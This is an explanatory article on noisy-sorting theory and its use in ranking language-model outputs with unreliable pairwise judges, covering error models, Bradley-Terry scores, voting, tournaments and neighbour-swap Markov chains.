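# Ranking AI Outputs with Error-Prone Pairwise Judges: What Noisy-Sorting Theory Says

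## Ranking outputs by pairwise judgement, and how a ranking is scored

Pairwise ranking orders a set of items by repeatedly asking which of two is better. In artificial intelligence the items are usually *outputs*, which can be the responses a language model (a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) gives to a question, documents, or, on a public leaderboard, whole models. The *judge* is a person or another language model, and it sometimes picks the worse output. The theory of noisy sorting covers how many of these unreliable comparisons a good ranking takes, and whether it is better to compare outputs that are adjacent or far apart in the current order.

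One use of ranking is to get a better answer than a model's first try. The model writes, say, eight answers and a judge picks the best. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) does this with a knockout tournament. Another use is training. A rater marks the better of two responses, and developers then train the model to produce more responses like it. The usual reason for collecting such preference data, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody has a formula for "good". Leaderboards use comparisons of outputs to rank whole models. On the website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In *$100M in eight months*, the site's chief executive, Angelopoulos,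 put the total at more than 82 million votes.

Having the judge score each output on its own would be cheaper, but scores tend to bunch. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about twenty different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses, the two scores were equal 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 saw the same pairs side by side, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of them. With ties counted as half right, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The share of a perfect selector's improvement over a random choice that the judge's picks captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one. The advantage of side-by-side comparison was also less dependable when the judge had to choose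 among four responses on a fixed budget.

Comparing every pair in a set of n outputs would take n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 outputs, so a ranking method needs a rule for choosing which pair the judge sees next. This rule is the *schedule*. Guan and Du's knockout needs only n−1 matches, or seven for eight answers, but it finds a winner and not a full order. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a method for improving solutions over several rounds, the judge compares each candidate with four others drawn at random. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) chooses pairs with an ordinary sorting algorithm, such as merge sort, which sorts 100 items in fewer than 600 comparisons. A schedule is *local* if it compares only outputs close together in the current order, and *global* if it compares outputs at any distance.

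### The basic model

The simplest theory assumes that the n outputs have a true order without ties, from rank 1 (the best) to rank n. When the judge compares two outputs, it names the better one with probability 1−p and the worse one with probability p. The *error rate* p is the same for every pair and is below one half. A judge with p = 0 is perfect, and one with p = 1/2 is no better than a coin toss. (If a judge erred more than half the time on every pair, reversing its answers would bring the error rate below one half.) *Sorting by Swaps with Noisy Comparisons* (Gavenčiak, Geissmann and Lengler, 2018) uses this model. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) uses essentially the same model, but there p is the probability of a *right* answer.

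Real judges may express no preference between two outputs. Guan and Du allow this and break ties at random. A random choice is wrong half the time, so abstentions raise the error rate. For example, a judge that abstains on 20% of pairs and errs on 10% of the rest has an effective p of 0.18.

The theory assumes that the outputs have a true order, and every measure of quality below depends on it. This is a large assumption. Solutions to a mathematics problem are right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two poems about a goldfish, and it is much less clear that a judge's preference between them can be wrong. People's preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no order agrees with all of them.

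### Measuring how wrong an order is

An *inversion* is a pair of outputs in the wrong order. In a simple count, an inversion between the outputs truly ranked 1 and 2 counts the same as one between those ranked 1 and 50, so a second measure, *weighted inversions*, multiplies each inversion by the gap in true rank. An output's *dislocation* is the number of places between its position in the ranking and its true rank. *Total dislocation* is the sum over all outputs, and *maximum dislocation* is the largest value for any one output.

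Suppose the true order of six outputs is A, B, C, D, E, F and a ranking puts them in the order B, A, F, C, D, E.

| Output | True rank | Position in the ranking | Dislocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Total dislocation is 8 and maximum dislocation is 3. The four inversions are B ahead of A, and F ahead of C, D and E. Their gaps in true rank are 1, 3, 2 and 1, so the weighted inversions total 7. Gavenčiak and colleagues prove that weighted inversions always equal half the sum of the squared dislocations, which gives the same total here, (1+1+1+1+1+9)/2 = 7.

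Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham showed in 1977 that total dislocation is at least the number of inversions and at most twice that number, so a ranking cannot do well on one and terribly on the other. Weighted inversions can diverge from both because they give long misplacements so much weight. Exchanging A and F in an otherwise perfect order of six produces nine inversions, a total dislocation of 10, and a weighted inversion score of 25.

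All four measures give a mistake the same weight wherever it falls in the list, so the orders B, A, C, D, E, F and A, B, C, D, F, E get identical scores. That may be reasonable for a leaderboard. But if a developer wants only the best of the six answers, the second order gives the right one and the first does not.

A count such as 200 inversions means little without a baseline, and the natural one is a random order. A random order puts each pair the wrong way round with probability one half, so it has n(n−1)/4 inversions on average, or 2,475 for 100 outputs. For weighted inversions, n−k pairs have a gap of k, so the gaps of all pairs add up to (n+1)n(n−1)/6. The random average is half of that, or 83,325 for 100 outputs. For total dislocation, each output is equally likely to land in any position. Averaged over all outputs, the distance from the correct position is (n²−1)/(3n), about a third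 of the list, which gives a total of (n²−1)/3. With 100 outputs that is 3,333, or about 33 places each. The maximum dislocation of a random order is much closer to the worst possible value. Among 100 outputs, the most misplaced one is typically about 90 places from its correct position.

Inversions and total dislocation in a random order both grow with the square of n, which gives a baseline for reading the theorems. If a method's total dislocation also grows like n², the method beats a random order by only a constant factor, however accurate its judge seems. If total dislocation grows like n, outputs are on average a fixed number of places from their correct positions, regardless of the list's length.

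### Scores and chances: the Bradley-Terry model

The basic model has the judge confuse the best output with the worst as often as it confuses two near-equals. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ties the chance of winning to the difference in quality. Each output i has a score θᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Writing wᵢ for e^θᵢ turns this into wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ), and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses both forms. Equal scores give an even chance. If the better output leads by 1, the judge gets the pair wrong 27% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 5%. Nobody observes the scores, so a computer fits them by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable, and the ranking follows from those values. Preference training commonly uses the same formula, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes. Arena uses it because it has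 a long record with paired comparisons, is quick to compute, and is easy to extend with factors such as writing style, according to the site's *FAQ*. In the week to 22 November 2026, Arena's top two models, both versions of Google's Gemini 4, had 1527 and 1520 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. If a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, as is customary for ratings of this type, the leader would win 51% of its votes against the runner-up and only 55% against a model in 18th place with 1490 points.

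### Swapping without end: Markov chains

Another way to rank outputs is to start with a list and correct it repeatedly. Each step picks two positions at random, at most r places apart, asks the judge to compare the outputs there, and swaps them if the judge prefers the lower one. The number r is the *swap range*; r = 1 allows only neighbours, and r = n allows any pair. Gavenčiak and colleagues analyse this process, which is a *Markov chain*, meaning that it moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states here are the possible orders, 720 of them for six outputs. The list keeps changing, because a wrong verdict can spoil even a perfect order, but the probabilities of the orders converge. Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B, and A is better. A step changes the order A, B to B, A with probability p, and changes B, A back with probability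 1−p. Let q be the long-run probability of the right order. In the long run the list must leave the right order as often as it returns to it, so qp = (1−q)(1−p), which gives q = 1−p. With p = 0.1 the list is right 90% of the time, and running the process for longer does not improve on that. These long-run probabilities, which one more step leaves unchanged, form the *stationary distribution*. Gavenčiak and colleagues show that for every swap range, and every p above zero and below one half, the process has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting order. One can therefore grade a swap range by the average number of inversions, or the average dislocation, under its stationary distribution.

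### Three questions about the errors

In the swapping process, each verdict is independent of the others, every pair is equally hard to judge, and the judge is unbiased. These are separate assumptions, and results about noisy sorting can change substantially when one of them fails.

A judge's errors are *independent* if it errs afresh each time it sees the same pair. Asking again then brings new information, and right answers eventually outnumber wrong ones. Feige and colleagues assume this. Errors are *persistent* if they fall at random across pairs but asking about a pair again returns the first answer. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, explain that no method can then reliably find the exact order, so the aim becomes a small dislocation. For example, if the judge reverses two outputs of adjacent rank, comparisons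 with the other outputs cannot reveal the mistake under a constant error rate, because every other output is better than both or worse than both. Language-model judges seem to lie between the two cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 closely matched pairs to two small, older OpenAI models 50 times. On average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair, yet one model never changed its verdict on eight of the pairs and the other never did on ten. An unchanging verdict can still be wrong every time. Arena is probably closer to independence, since two votes on the same pair of models usually come from different people with different questions.

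Under Bradley-Terry, p varies from pair to pair, and Landesberg's data show the same pattern: GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in quality and on 94.1% of those with a large one. Some of the theory allows for this. Geissmann and colleagues give each pair its own error rate and require only that none exceeds a ceiling. But the variation matters when choosing between local and global schedules, because a constant p makes a comparison of neighbours as reliable as any other, whereas in practice neighbours in a decent ranking are the hardest pairs to judge. How to interpret a mistake also depends on the pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that a flipped verdict on a close pair is the noise that Bradley-Terry predicts, while a flip on a pair far apart in quality is strong evidence of a fault in the judge.

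**Are the errors biased?** *Biased* errors favour some feature, such as length or being shown first, regardless of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models them by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a judge that prefers elaborate answers compares θ plus a bonus for elaboration. Suppose a plain answer leads an elaborate one by 0.5 in quality and the bonus is 1. The judge then scores the elaborate answer 0.5 higher and picks it 62% of the time. The basic model rules out an error rate above one half, and at such a rate, asking more often makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Reversing all the judge's answers would not fix this, because the judge is still right more often than not on pairs of equally elaborate answers. Errors can be biased even when they are fresh, meaning that the judge draws each verdict independently of the earlier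 ones. The paper shows that a ranking that ignores the bonus would still settle on the wrong order for such a pair, however many comparisons it used.

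## Repeating comparisons when errors are independent

When errors are independent, repeating a comparison can make its verdict as reliable as one likes, so the exact order can be recovered with high probability. Feige and colleagues worked out how much repetition this takes. In their model, each comparison is wrong with probability at most p, and the choice of each new pair may depend on earlier verdicts. They fix a tolerance Q, say 5%, and require the final answer to be right with probability at least 1−Q, whatever the true order is. This is a strict standard, because a ranking of 100 outputs with a single neighbouring pair reversed counts as a failure. Most of their results give only the order of growth of the number of comparisons. A number "of order n log n" is roughly a constant times n log n, where the constant may depend on p but not on n or Q.

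Asking the judge only once per pair leads to many ranking errors. Quicksort, for example, picks one output at random as a pivot, compares every other output with it, splits the list into better and worse, and repeats this within each part. A wrong verdict sends an output to the wrong side of the pivot, and it stays there. If the output has true rank i and the pivot has true rank q, the mistake adds |i−q| inversions. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) derives the expected total for small p as p(n² + 3n − 2(n+1)Hₙ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 100 outputs that is about 9,250p. Quicksort makes about 650 comparisons on such a list, so each wrong verdict adds about 14 inversions on average. The total grows like n², as it does for a random order.

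### A vote on every comparison

The simplest remedy is to have the judge compare each pair several times and take the majority answer. If the judge errs with probability p = 0.2, a majority of three votes is wrong 10.4% of the time, a majority of nine 2.0%, and a majority of 33 about 0.0055%. The error probability falls exponentially with the number of votes.

The number of votes each pair needs depends on the length of the list. Merge sort makes at most 573 comparisons on 100 outputs. If every majority is right, the ranking is the same as with a perfect judge. The chance that at least one majority is wrong is no more than the sum of their individual error rates. With 33 votes per pair, that sum is at most 573 × 0.0055%, or about 3%, which meets a 5% tolerance and takes up to 18,909 votes. Nine votes per pair would be far too few. At the resulting 2% error rate, about 540 comparisons would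 produce about 11 wrong majorities, and in merge sort each one puts a pair in the wrong order.

If a method makes N comparisons with a perfect judge, it generally needs on the order of log(N/Q) votes per comparison with an error-prone one to keep its overall chance of failure below Q. For sorting n items, this raises the total from order n log n to order n log² n, as *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) notes. In *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) prove that merge sort cannot avoid this increase by using a fixed average number of votes per comparison, because its chance of failure then does not shrink to zero as the list grows.

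Voting remains a standard tool. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) looks for the lowest point of a function by asking which of two points has the lower value, and it uses majority votes to extend this method to noisy answers. It notes that the model does not cover persistent errors or pairs so close that the answers are nearly a coin toss. The calculation would also fail if votes tended to be wrong together.

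A fixed number of votes is wasteful, because on most pairs one output soon pulls ahead. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, describe a stopping rule that takes advantage of this. It starts with even odds on which output is better and multiplies or divides them by (1−p)/p after each verdict. It stops when the chance of a mistake falls to a chosen level δ. At p = 0.2 each verdict changes the odds by a factor of four, so reaching 99 to 1 takes a lead of four votes. The lead grows by 1−2p = 0.6 votes per comparison on average, and the rule stops after fewer than seven comparisons on average. A fixed majority vote needs 13 for the same 1% error. When δ is small, the average is about

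log(1/δ) / [(1−2p) log((1−p)/p)].

This reduces the number of comparisons by a constant factor, but the number per pair still grows with log n when the error tolerance per pair must shrink like 1/n.

### A binary search that can back up

Feige and colleagues remove the extra logarithm by inserting outputs one at a time into a sorted list. They find each new output's place by binary search, which compares it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Their search can backtrack, so it tolerates mistakes, whereas an ordinary binary search never revisits a decision, so every decision has to be nearly certain.

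The possible positions form a tree. The top node stands for the whole list, its two children for the upper and lower halves, and each leaf for a single gap between neighbouring outputs. The search starts at the top and repeats one kind of step:

1. Compare the new output with the two ends of the current interval.
2. If either verdict puts it outside, go back up to the parent node.
3. If it fits, compare it with the middle output and go down to the half that the verdict indicates.
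4. At a leaf there is no middle output, so keep checking the two ends. Add one to a counter when the check succeeds and take one off when it fails. If a check fails with the counter at zero, go back up.

After a fixed number of steps, the search stops and inserts the output at the leaf it has reached.

Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E, F, G from best to worst, and the new output X belongs between C and D. The judge first compares X with D and correctly prefers X, so the search moves to the part above D. There the judge compares X with B and wrongly prefers X, so the search moves to the part above B. The next step checks that interval by comparing X with B again. This time the judge prefers B, and the search backs up. It checks X against D, compares X with B, and moves to the part between B and D. A comparison with C then leads to the right gap. Further checks against C and D raise the counter,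 and each later mistake lowers it by only one.

To see why this works, we can treat the counter at each leaf as a chain of extra nodes hanging from that leaf. From any node, exactly one neighbouring node is closer to the end of the correct chain. That node is below if the current interval contains X, and above otherwise. Each step uses at most three comparisons and goes the right way if they are all correct. Feige and colleagues want this to happen with probability at least 2/3, which holds if each comparison is wrong at most 12.6% of the time. At p = 0.2, making each comparison three times and taking the majority result brings the error rate below that limit.

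After m steps, the search has on average taken at least m/3 more steps forward than back. It ends at the correct leaf if the forward steps outnumber the backward steps by more than the depth of the tree, about log₂ n. A standard bound on sums of independent random steps shows that this happens with probability at least 1−Q after a suitable multiple of log(n/Q) steps. The number of votes within each step depends only on p, so the search takes on the order of log(n/Q) comparisons.

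Sorting takes n such insertions. If each has a tolerance of Q/n, the chance that any of them fails is at most Q. Each insertion takes on the order of log(n²/Q) comparisons, which is at most twice log(n/Q), so sorting takes on the order of n log(n/Q). When Q is fixed, an unreliable judge therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by a constant, however long the list. Merge sort does not achieve this constant factor. Feige and colleagues show that merging two sorted lists, which takes about n comparisons with a perfect judge, takes on the order of n log(n/Q) with a noisy one, and merge sort has about log₂ n levels of merging.

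### Why sorting cannot take fewer comparisons

There are n! possible orders of n outputs, and a perfect verdict at best halves the number remaining. Sorting 100 outputs therefore takes at least log₂(100!), or about 525, comparisons even without errors. This minimum grows like n log n. A noisy verdict carries less information than a perfect one.

*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that the tolerance Q also adds to the number of comparisons needed. The proof considers the true order and an order that differs only by swapping two neighbours. As with persistent errors, only direct comparisons of the two neighbours can tell these orders apart. If a method makes T comparisons, at least one neighbouring pair gets no more than about T/n of them on average. With k comparisons on a pair, the method mistakes one order for the other with probability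 at least ¼e^(−kD), where D = (1−2p) ln((1−p)/p). To keep this below Q, every neighbouring pair needs about ln(1/Q)/D comparisons, or n ln(1/Q)/D in total. Adding this to the n log n from the counting argument gives n log(n/Q), the same growth as the insertion method.

### The best output and the top k

A developer who wants only the best of n answers can get it much more cheaply. The method of Feige and colleagues is a knockout tournament in which pairs play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on, with the majority deciding each match. They compare it to the NBA championship. Later rounds have more games but fewer matches, so the total is at most

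n × (1/2 + 3/4 + 5/8 + 7/16 + …) = 3n.

With 128 outputs, the growing schedule, which plays more games per match in later rounds, takes 367 games over seven rounds. At p = 0.2, the best output wins 63% of the time. A knockout with one game per match takes 127 games, but the best output wins only 21% of the time because it must win seven games in a row. Playing three games in every match takes 381 games, slightly more than the growing schedule, and the best output wins only 46% of the time. A mistake in any round can eliminate the best output, but guarding against one in the final takes far fewer extra games than in the first round because there is only one final. With eight outputs, the growing schedule raises the best output's chance of winning from 51% to 68% and takes 15 games instead of seven.

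The best output still has at most a 1−p chance of winning the tournament, because it plays only a single game in the first round. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a constant times log(1/Q) reduces the chance of failure to Q. The total number of games is then of order n log(1/Q), with no additional factor that grows with the length of the list.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, find the exact constant: when Q is small, the best possible method takes about n ln(1/Q)/D comparisons, with the same D as above. Their method finds the best of a small random sample, tests every other output against it, and then holds a tournament among the few that seem better, so nearly all the comparisons go into the tests. For 100 outputs and Q = 1%, the formula gives about 550 comparisons at p = 0.2 and about 5,700 at p = 0.4.

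Finding the top k falls between these two tasks in difficulty. Feige and colleagues run a tournament reliable enough that each of the top k loses only to better outputs. They then remove the winner, replay the matches along its path to the final, and repeat until they have k winners. This takes on the order of n log(k/Q) comparisons for k up to n/2. The log k arises because, with a fixed number of comparisons per output, the probability that errors make at least one of the top k look bad grows with k.

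| Task | Perfect judge | Noisy judge, tolerance Q |
|---|---|---|
| Place one output in a sorted list | log n | log(n/Q) |
| Find the best output | n | n log(1/Q) |
| Find the top k (k at most n/2) | n | n log(k/Q) |
| Merge two sorted lists | n | n log(n/Q) |
| Sort the whole list | n log n | n log(n/Q) |

Separating the better half of a list from the worse half takes far fewer comparisons than sorting it if the judge is perfect, but with a noisy judge the two numbers grow at the same rate. *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* (Braverman, Mao and Weinberg, 2016) proves that even finding the median of n outputs with probability 2/3 takes on the order of n log n comparisons. So, judging by growth rate alone, a developer who plans to keep the better half of a large batch might as well rank the whole batch.

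Theorists still lack a general account of which problems need the extra logarithmic factor. Without noise, it takes n readings to decide whether at least one of n hidden bits is a 1, or whether the number of 1s is even. With noise, the first problem still takes on the order of n readings, but the second takes on the order of n log n. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, prove that any yes-or-no question about such bits needs at least on the order of I log I noisy readings, where I is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. For the even-or-odd question, flipping any bit changes the answer, so I = n. They derive this result from a more general bound, which also recovers most of the previously known lower bounds but is not always tight.

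### Many comparisons at once

The results so far assume that a method can see each verdict before choosing the next pair. A method that has to choose all its comparisons in advance needs many more of them. Zhu and colleagues show in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* that finding the best output then takes at least on the order of n² comparisons, and sorting takes on the order of n² log n. This is because any two outputs might be the best two, so a fixed plan has to cover every pair.

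Feige and colleagues study the middle ground, where many comparisons run at once but each output takes part in only one at a time. Their growing tournament is slow in this setting, taking 1 + 3 + … + 13 = 49 rounds for 128 outputs. They give a faster tournament that needs of order log(n/Q) rounds, with the total number of comparisons still of order n log(1/Q). It places the outputs on the nodes of a tree. Each output competes in a small contest with the two below it, and the winner takes the upper node. Even and odd levels take turns holding these contests. The best output may lose some contests, but on average it climbs. Once an output reaches the top, its wins are counted so that a single unlucky loss does not displace it. They also show that a randomized method can sort the outputs in of order log n rounds of n comparisons each.

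The limit of one game a day suits sports teams better than texts, since a developer can send copies of the same response to many judges at once. Braverman and colleagues drop the limit and count only the rounds. They had peer grading in mind, where a round of marking might take a week. With high probability, four rounds are enough to separate the top k outputs from the rest without mistakes, using on the order of n log n/(1−2p)² comparisons. In a single round of dn comparisons, the best method puts on the order of n/(d(1−2p)²) outputs in the wrong group, so doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves the mistakes.

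### The exact cost of sorting

Growth rates omit constant factors, which can be enormous. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) studies how to decide whether at least k of n items have some property, a problem Feige and colleagues (1994) used to prove their top-k bound. In an example with p = 1/3, the best method needs about 2.5 n ln n readings, while the 1994 analysis only placed the number between 0.05 and 434 times n ln n.

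For sorting, Gu and Xu settled the constant. To find the exact order with a chance of failure that shrinks to zero as n grows, the best possible method needs about

n log₂ n × [ 1/I(p) + 1/((1−2p) log₂((1−p)/p)) ]

comparisons, where

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p).

I(p) is the most information, in bits, that one verdict can carry. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. A judge that is right four times out of five (p = 0.2) provides at most 0.278 bits per comparison.

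The first term is the number of comparisons needed to identify one order among n!, which takes about n log₂ n bits at I(p) bits per verdict. The second is the number needed to confirm the order of neighbouring items. It equals the number needed to test n pairs with the stopping rule above, with an allowed error of about 1/n each. Even a method that began with the right order would need this many comparisons to confirm it.

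| Error rate p | I(p) | Identifying the order | Confirming neighbours | Total for 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 1,250 | 262 | 1,510 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 2,390 | 554 | 2,940 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 5,600 | 1,360 | 6,960 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 22,900 | 5,680 | 28,500 |

At p = 0.2, roughly GPT-5's error rate in Landesberg's side-by-side test, the formula gives about 2,900 comparisons, fewer than the 4,950 needed to compare every pair once. At p = 0.4, it gives about 28,500, or nearly six for every pair. As p approaches one half, the number of comparisons grows like 1/(1−2p)², so halving a judge's advantage over a coin toss quadruples it.

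The two comparison counts add up because the same comparison cannot serve both purposes. To show this, Gu and Xu divide the true order into consecutive groups of about log₂ n outputs and consider an easier problem, in which any comparison within a group reveals, without error, that the two outputs belong together, and the method does not have to sort the groups internally. Even this easier problem requires about n log₂ n/I(p) comparisons between outputs in different groups. Confirming the neighbours takes additional comparisons within groups. This bears on the choice between local and global schedules, because at p = 0.2 an optimal method makes about four fifths of its comparisons between groups and uses the rest to settle the order among close neighbours.

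The method that achieves the bound follows the same division. It sorts a random sample of about n/log₂ n outputs, then uses noisy binary search to assign each remaining output to a gap in the sorted sample, allowing some mistakes. Next, it sorts the small group in each gap, comparing neighbours until it is nearly certain of their order. Finally, it finds the outputs assigned to the wrong gap and reinserts them.

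Pure insertion sort cannot match this. It has to confirm each new output against the neighbours on both sides, and a later insertion between two neighbours makes their earlier test redundant. Gu and Xu show that this doubles the second term, which at p = 0.2 raises the total for 100 outputs from about 2,900 to about 3,500.

In *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, Wang and colleagues express the same question as a rate, following Claude Shannon's theory of communication over noisy channels. They divide n log₂ n, the approximate number of comparisons needed with a perfect judge, by the number a method makes. The *noisy sorting capacity* is the highest ratio at which the chance of failure still goes to zero as the list grows. They proved that it is between I(p)/2 and I(p), or between 0.139 and 0.278 at p = 0.2. Gu and Xu's formula gives the exact value, 0.226, which means that a long sort with such a judge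 needs about 4.4 times as many comparisons as one with a perfect judge.

The formula is *asymptotic*, meaning that its relative error vanishes only as n goes to infinity, and n = 100 is not large enough to ignore that error. For 100 outputs, n log₂ n is 664, while identifying their order takes 525 bits of information. The proof also relies on each gap in the random sample containing at most 3(log₂ n)² outputs, which is 132 for n = 100, more than the whole list. The figures of 2,900 and 28,500 are therefore rough estimates, and a real method could need noticeably more or fewer comparisons, depending partly on how much risk of a wrong order the developer accepts.

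## Comparing only neighbours in the current order

Merge sort, noisy binary search and knockout tournaments all use earlier verdicts to choose the next pair. The swapping process of Gavenčiak and colleagues picks its pairs at random instead. It starts from a random order and keeps no record of the verdicts, so only the current order carries over to the next step. With a swap range of r = 1, the smallest possible, each step picks one of the n−1 pairs of neighbours uniformly at random and swaps the two if the judge prefers the lower-ranked one. This range reaches a better order than larger ranges do, but takes longer.

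Probability theorists know the r = 1 process as *biased card shuffling*. In *Mixing Times of the biased card shuffling and the asymmetric exclusion process*, Benjamini, Berger and colleagues analyse a version in which the dealer picks two adjacent cards from a numbered deck and tosses a biased coin to decide whether the lower number goes first. They point out that this is a randomized bubble sort with the noisy comparisons of Feige and colleagues. Results about shuffled decks therefore apply directly to ranking a list of outputs with a judge that has a constant error rate.

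### The long-run probability of each order

Take an order in which two neighbours stand correctly, and a second order that differs only in having these two reversed. No other output stands between them, so the second order has exactly one more inversion. The list moves from the first order to the second if the process picks this pair and the judge errs, which has probability p/(n−1). It moves back with probability (1−p)/(n−1). If the long-run probabilities of the two orders are π₁ and π₂, the moves between them balance when

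π₁ × p/(n−1) = π₂ × (1−p)/(n−1), or π₂ = π₁ × p/(1−p).

When the moves between every two orders balance like this, a condition known as *detailed balance*, each order gains as much probability as it loses at every step, so the distribution is stationary. Write q for p/(1−p). Each additional inversion multiplies an order's probability by q, which gives

probability of an order with I inversions = q^I / Z,

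where Z is the sum of q^I over all n! orders.

With three outputs, A, B and C from best to worst, and p = 0.2, q is 0.25 and the six orders have these probabilities:

| Order | Inversions | q^I | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 61.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.25 | 15.2% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.25 | 15.2% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.0625 | 3.8% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.0625 | 3.8% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.0156 | 1.0% |

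The average is 0.49 inversions, against 1.5 for a random order.

Statisticians call this a *Mallows distribution*. Diaconis and Ram describe in *Analysis of systematic scan Metropolis algorithms using Iwahori-Hecke algebra techniques* how Colin Mallows reached it from a different starting point. He imagined a person who compares every pair once, and he considered only the cases in which the answers form a consistent order. With a constant error rate, the answers give a particular order with I inversions if the judge errs on exactly those I pairs, which has probability p^I (1−p)^(n(n−1)/2 − I), again proportional to q^I. So neighbour swapping produces each order as often as a judge who compares all the pairs and starts afresh whenever the answers contain a cycle. For three outputs at p = 0.2, the answers are free of cycles 84% of the time, but for 100 outputs they almost never are, so starting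 afresh would be impractical.

### How far the long-run order is from the true one

For error rates below one third, Gavenčiak and colleagues prove that in the long run

p(n−1) ≤ average inversions ≤ average weighted inversions ≤ 2pn/(1−3p),

apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as n grows. For 100 outputs and p = 0.2, the two ends of this range are 19.8 and 100. Both ends grow like n, so the average output is only a bounded number of places from its true rank, however long the list. They also prove that, with probability at least 1−1/n, the maximum dislocation is at most a constant times log n.

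Their proof of the upper bound replaces the list by n−1 simpler ones. For each k from 1 to n−1, mark the k best outputs with 0 and the others with 1. The order B, A, F, C, D, E, which has a weighted inversion score of 7, gives five sequences:

| Outputs marked 0 | Sequence | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 2 |
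| A, B, C, D, E | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 |

An inversion in these sequences is a 1 anywhere ahead of a 0. Two outputs whose true ranks differ by w have different marks in exactly w of the sequences, so if they are in the wrong order, they add w inversions to the total. The total across all the sequences therefore equals the weighted inversions of the original order, here 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7.

Each comparison acts on all the sequences at once, but it changes nothing in a sequence where the two marks are equal. In any one sequence, the number of inversions rises by one if the judge errs where a 0 is directly followed by a 1, and falls by one if the judge is right where a 1 is directly followed by a 0. A sequence has at most one more "01" than "10". For example, 0 0 1 0 0 1 has two places where an error adds an inversion and one where a correct verdict removes one. Except when the sequence is fully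 sorted or fully reversed, the number of inversions is therefore at most c = 2p/(1−p) times as likely to rise as to fall.

If p is below one third, c is below 1, so the number of inversions behaves at worst like a random walk that drifts down towards zero. Its long-run average is c/(1−c), which equals 2p/(1−3p), and adding up the n−1 sequences gives the theorem's upper bound. The bound on maximum dislocation follows from the same walk. If an output is d places from its true rank, at least one of the sequences has d or more inversions, and the probability that the walk is that high falls exponentially with d.

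The limit of one third arises because the proof treats every sequence as if it had twice as many places to go wrong as to go right. The process does not deteriorate abruptly at one third, and the Mallows formula gives sharper numbers for every p below one half.

To get them, build an order by inserting the outputs from best to worst, as Pinsky (2020), in *Comparing the inversion statistic for distribution-biased and distribution-shifted permutations*, does. Each new output belongs at the end of the list so far. Put it there with a probability proportional to 1, one place higher with a probability proportional to q, two places higher with q², and so on. Every place it moves up puts it ahead of one better output and so adds one inversion. Later insertions leave that pair's order alone. An order with I inversions thus gets a probability proportional to q^I, which is the Mallows distribution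 again. The number of inversions is now a sum of independent contributions, one from each output. Except for the first few outputs, each contributes very nearly

q/(1−q) = p/(1−2p)

inversions on average, so the total is about np/(1−2p). Pinsky proves that the number of inversions per output settles at this value for any q below 1. Gavenčiak and colleagues had seen in simulations that the total was proportional to n, but they left its dependence on p as an unknown function.

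At p = 0.2, each output contributes a third of an inversion, so 100 outputs have about 33 inverted pairs out of 4,950, compared with 2,475 on average in a random order. Diaconis and Ram's exact formulas give an average of 32.8 inversions and a standard deviation of 6.6. The distribution is close to a bell curve, so about 95% of the time the list has between 20 and 46 inversions. Applying the Mallows formula to the 0-1 sequences gives an average of about 53 weighted inversions, roughly half the theorem's bound. At p = 0.3, the bound is 600 and the exact average is about 170.

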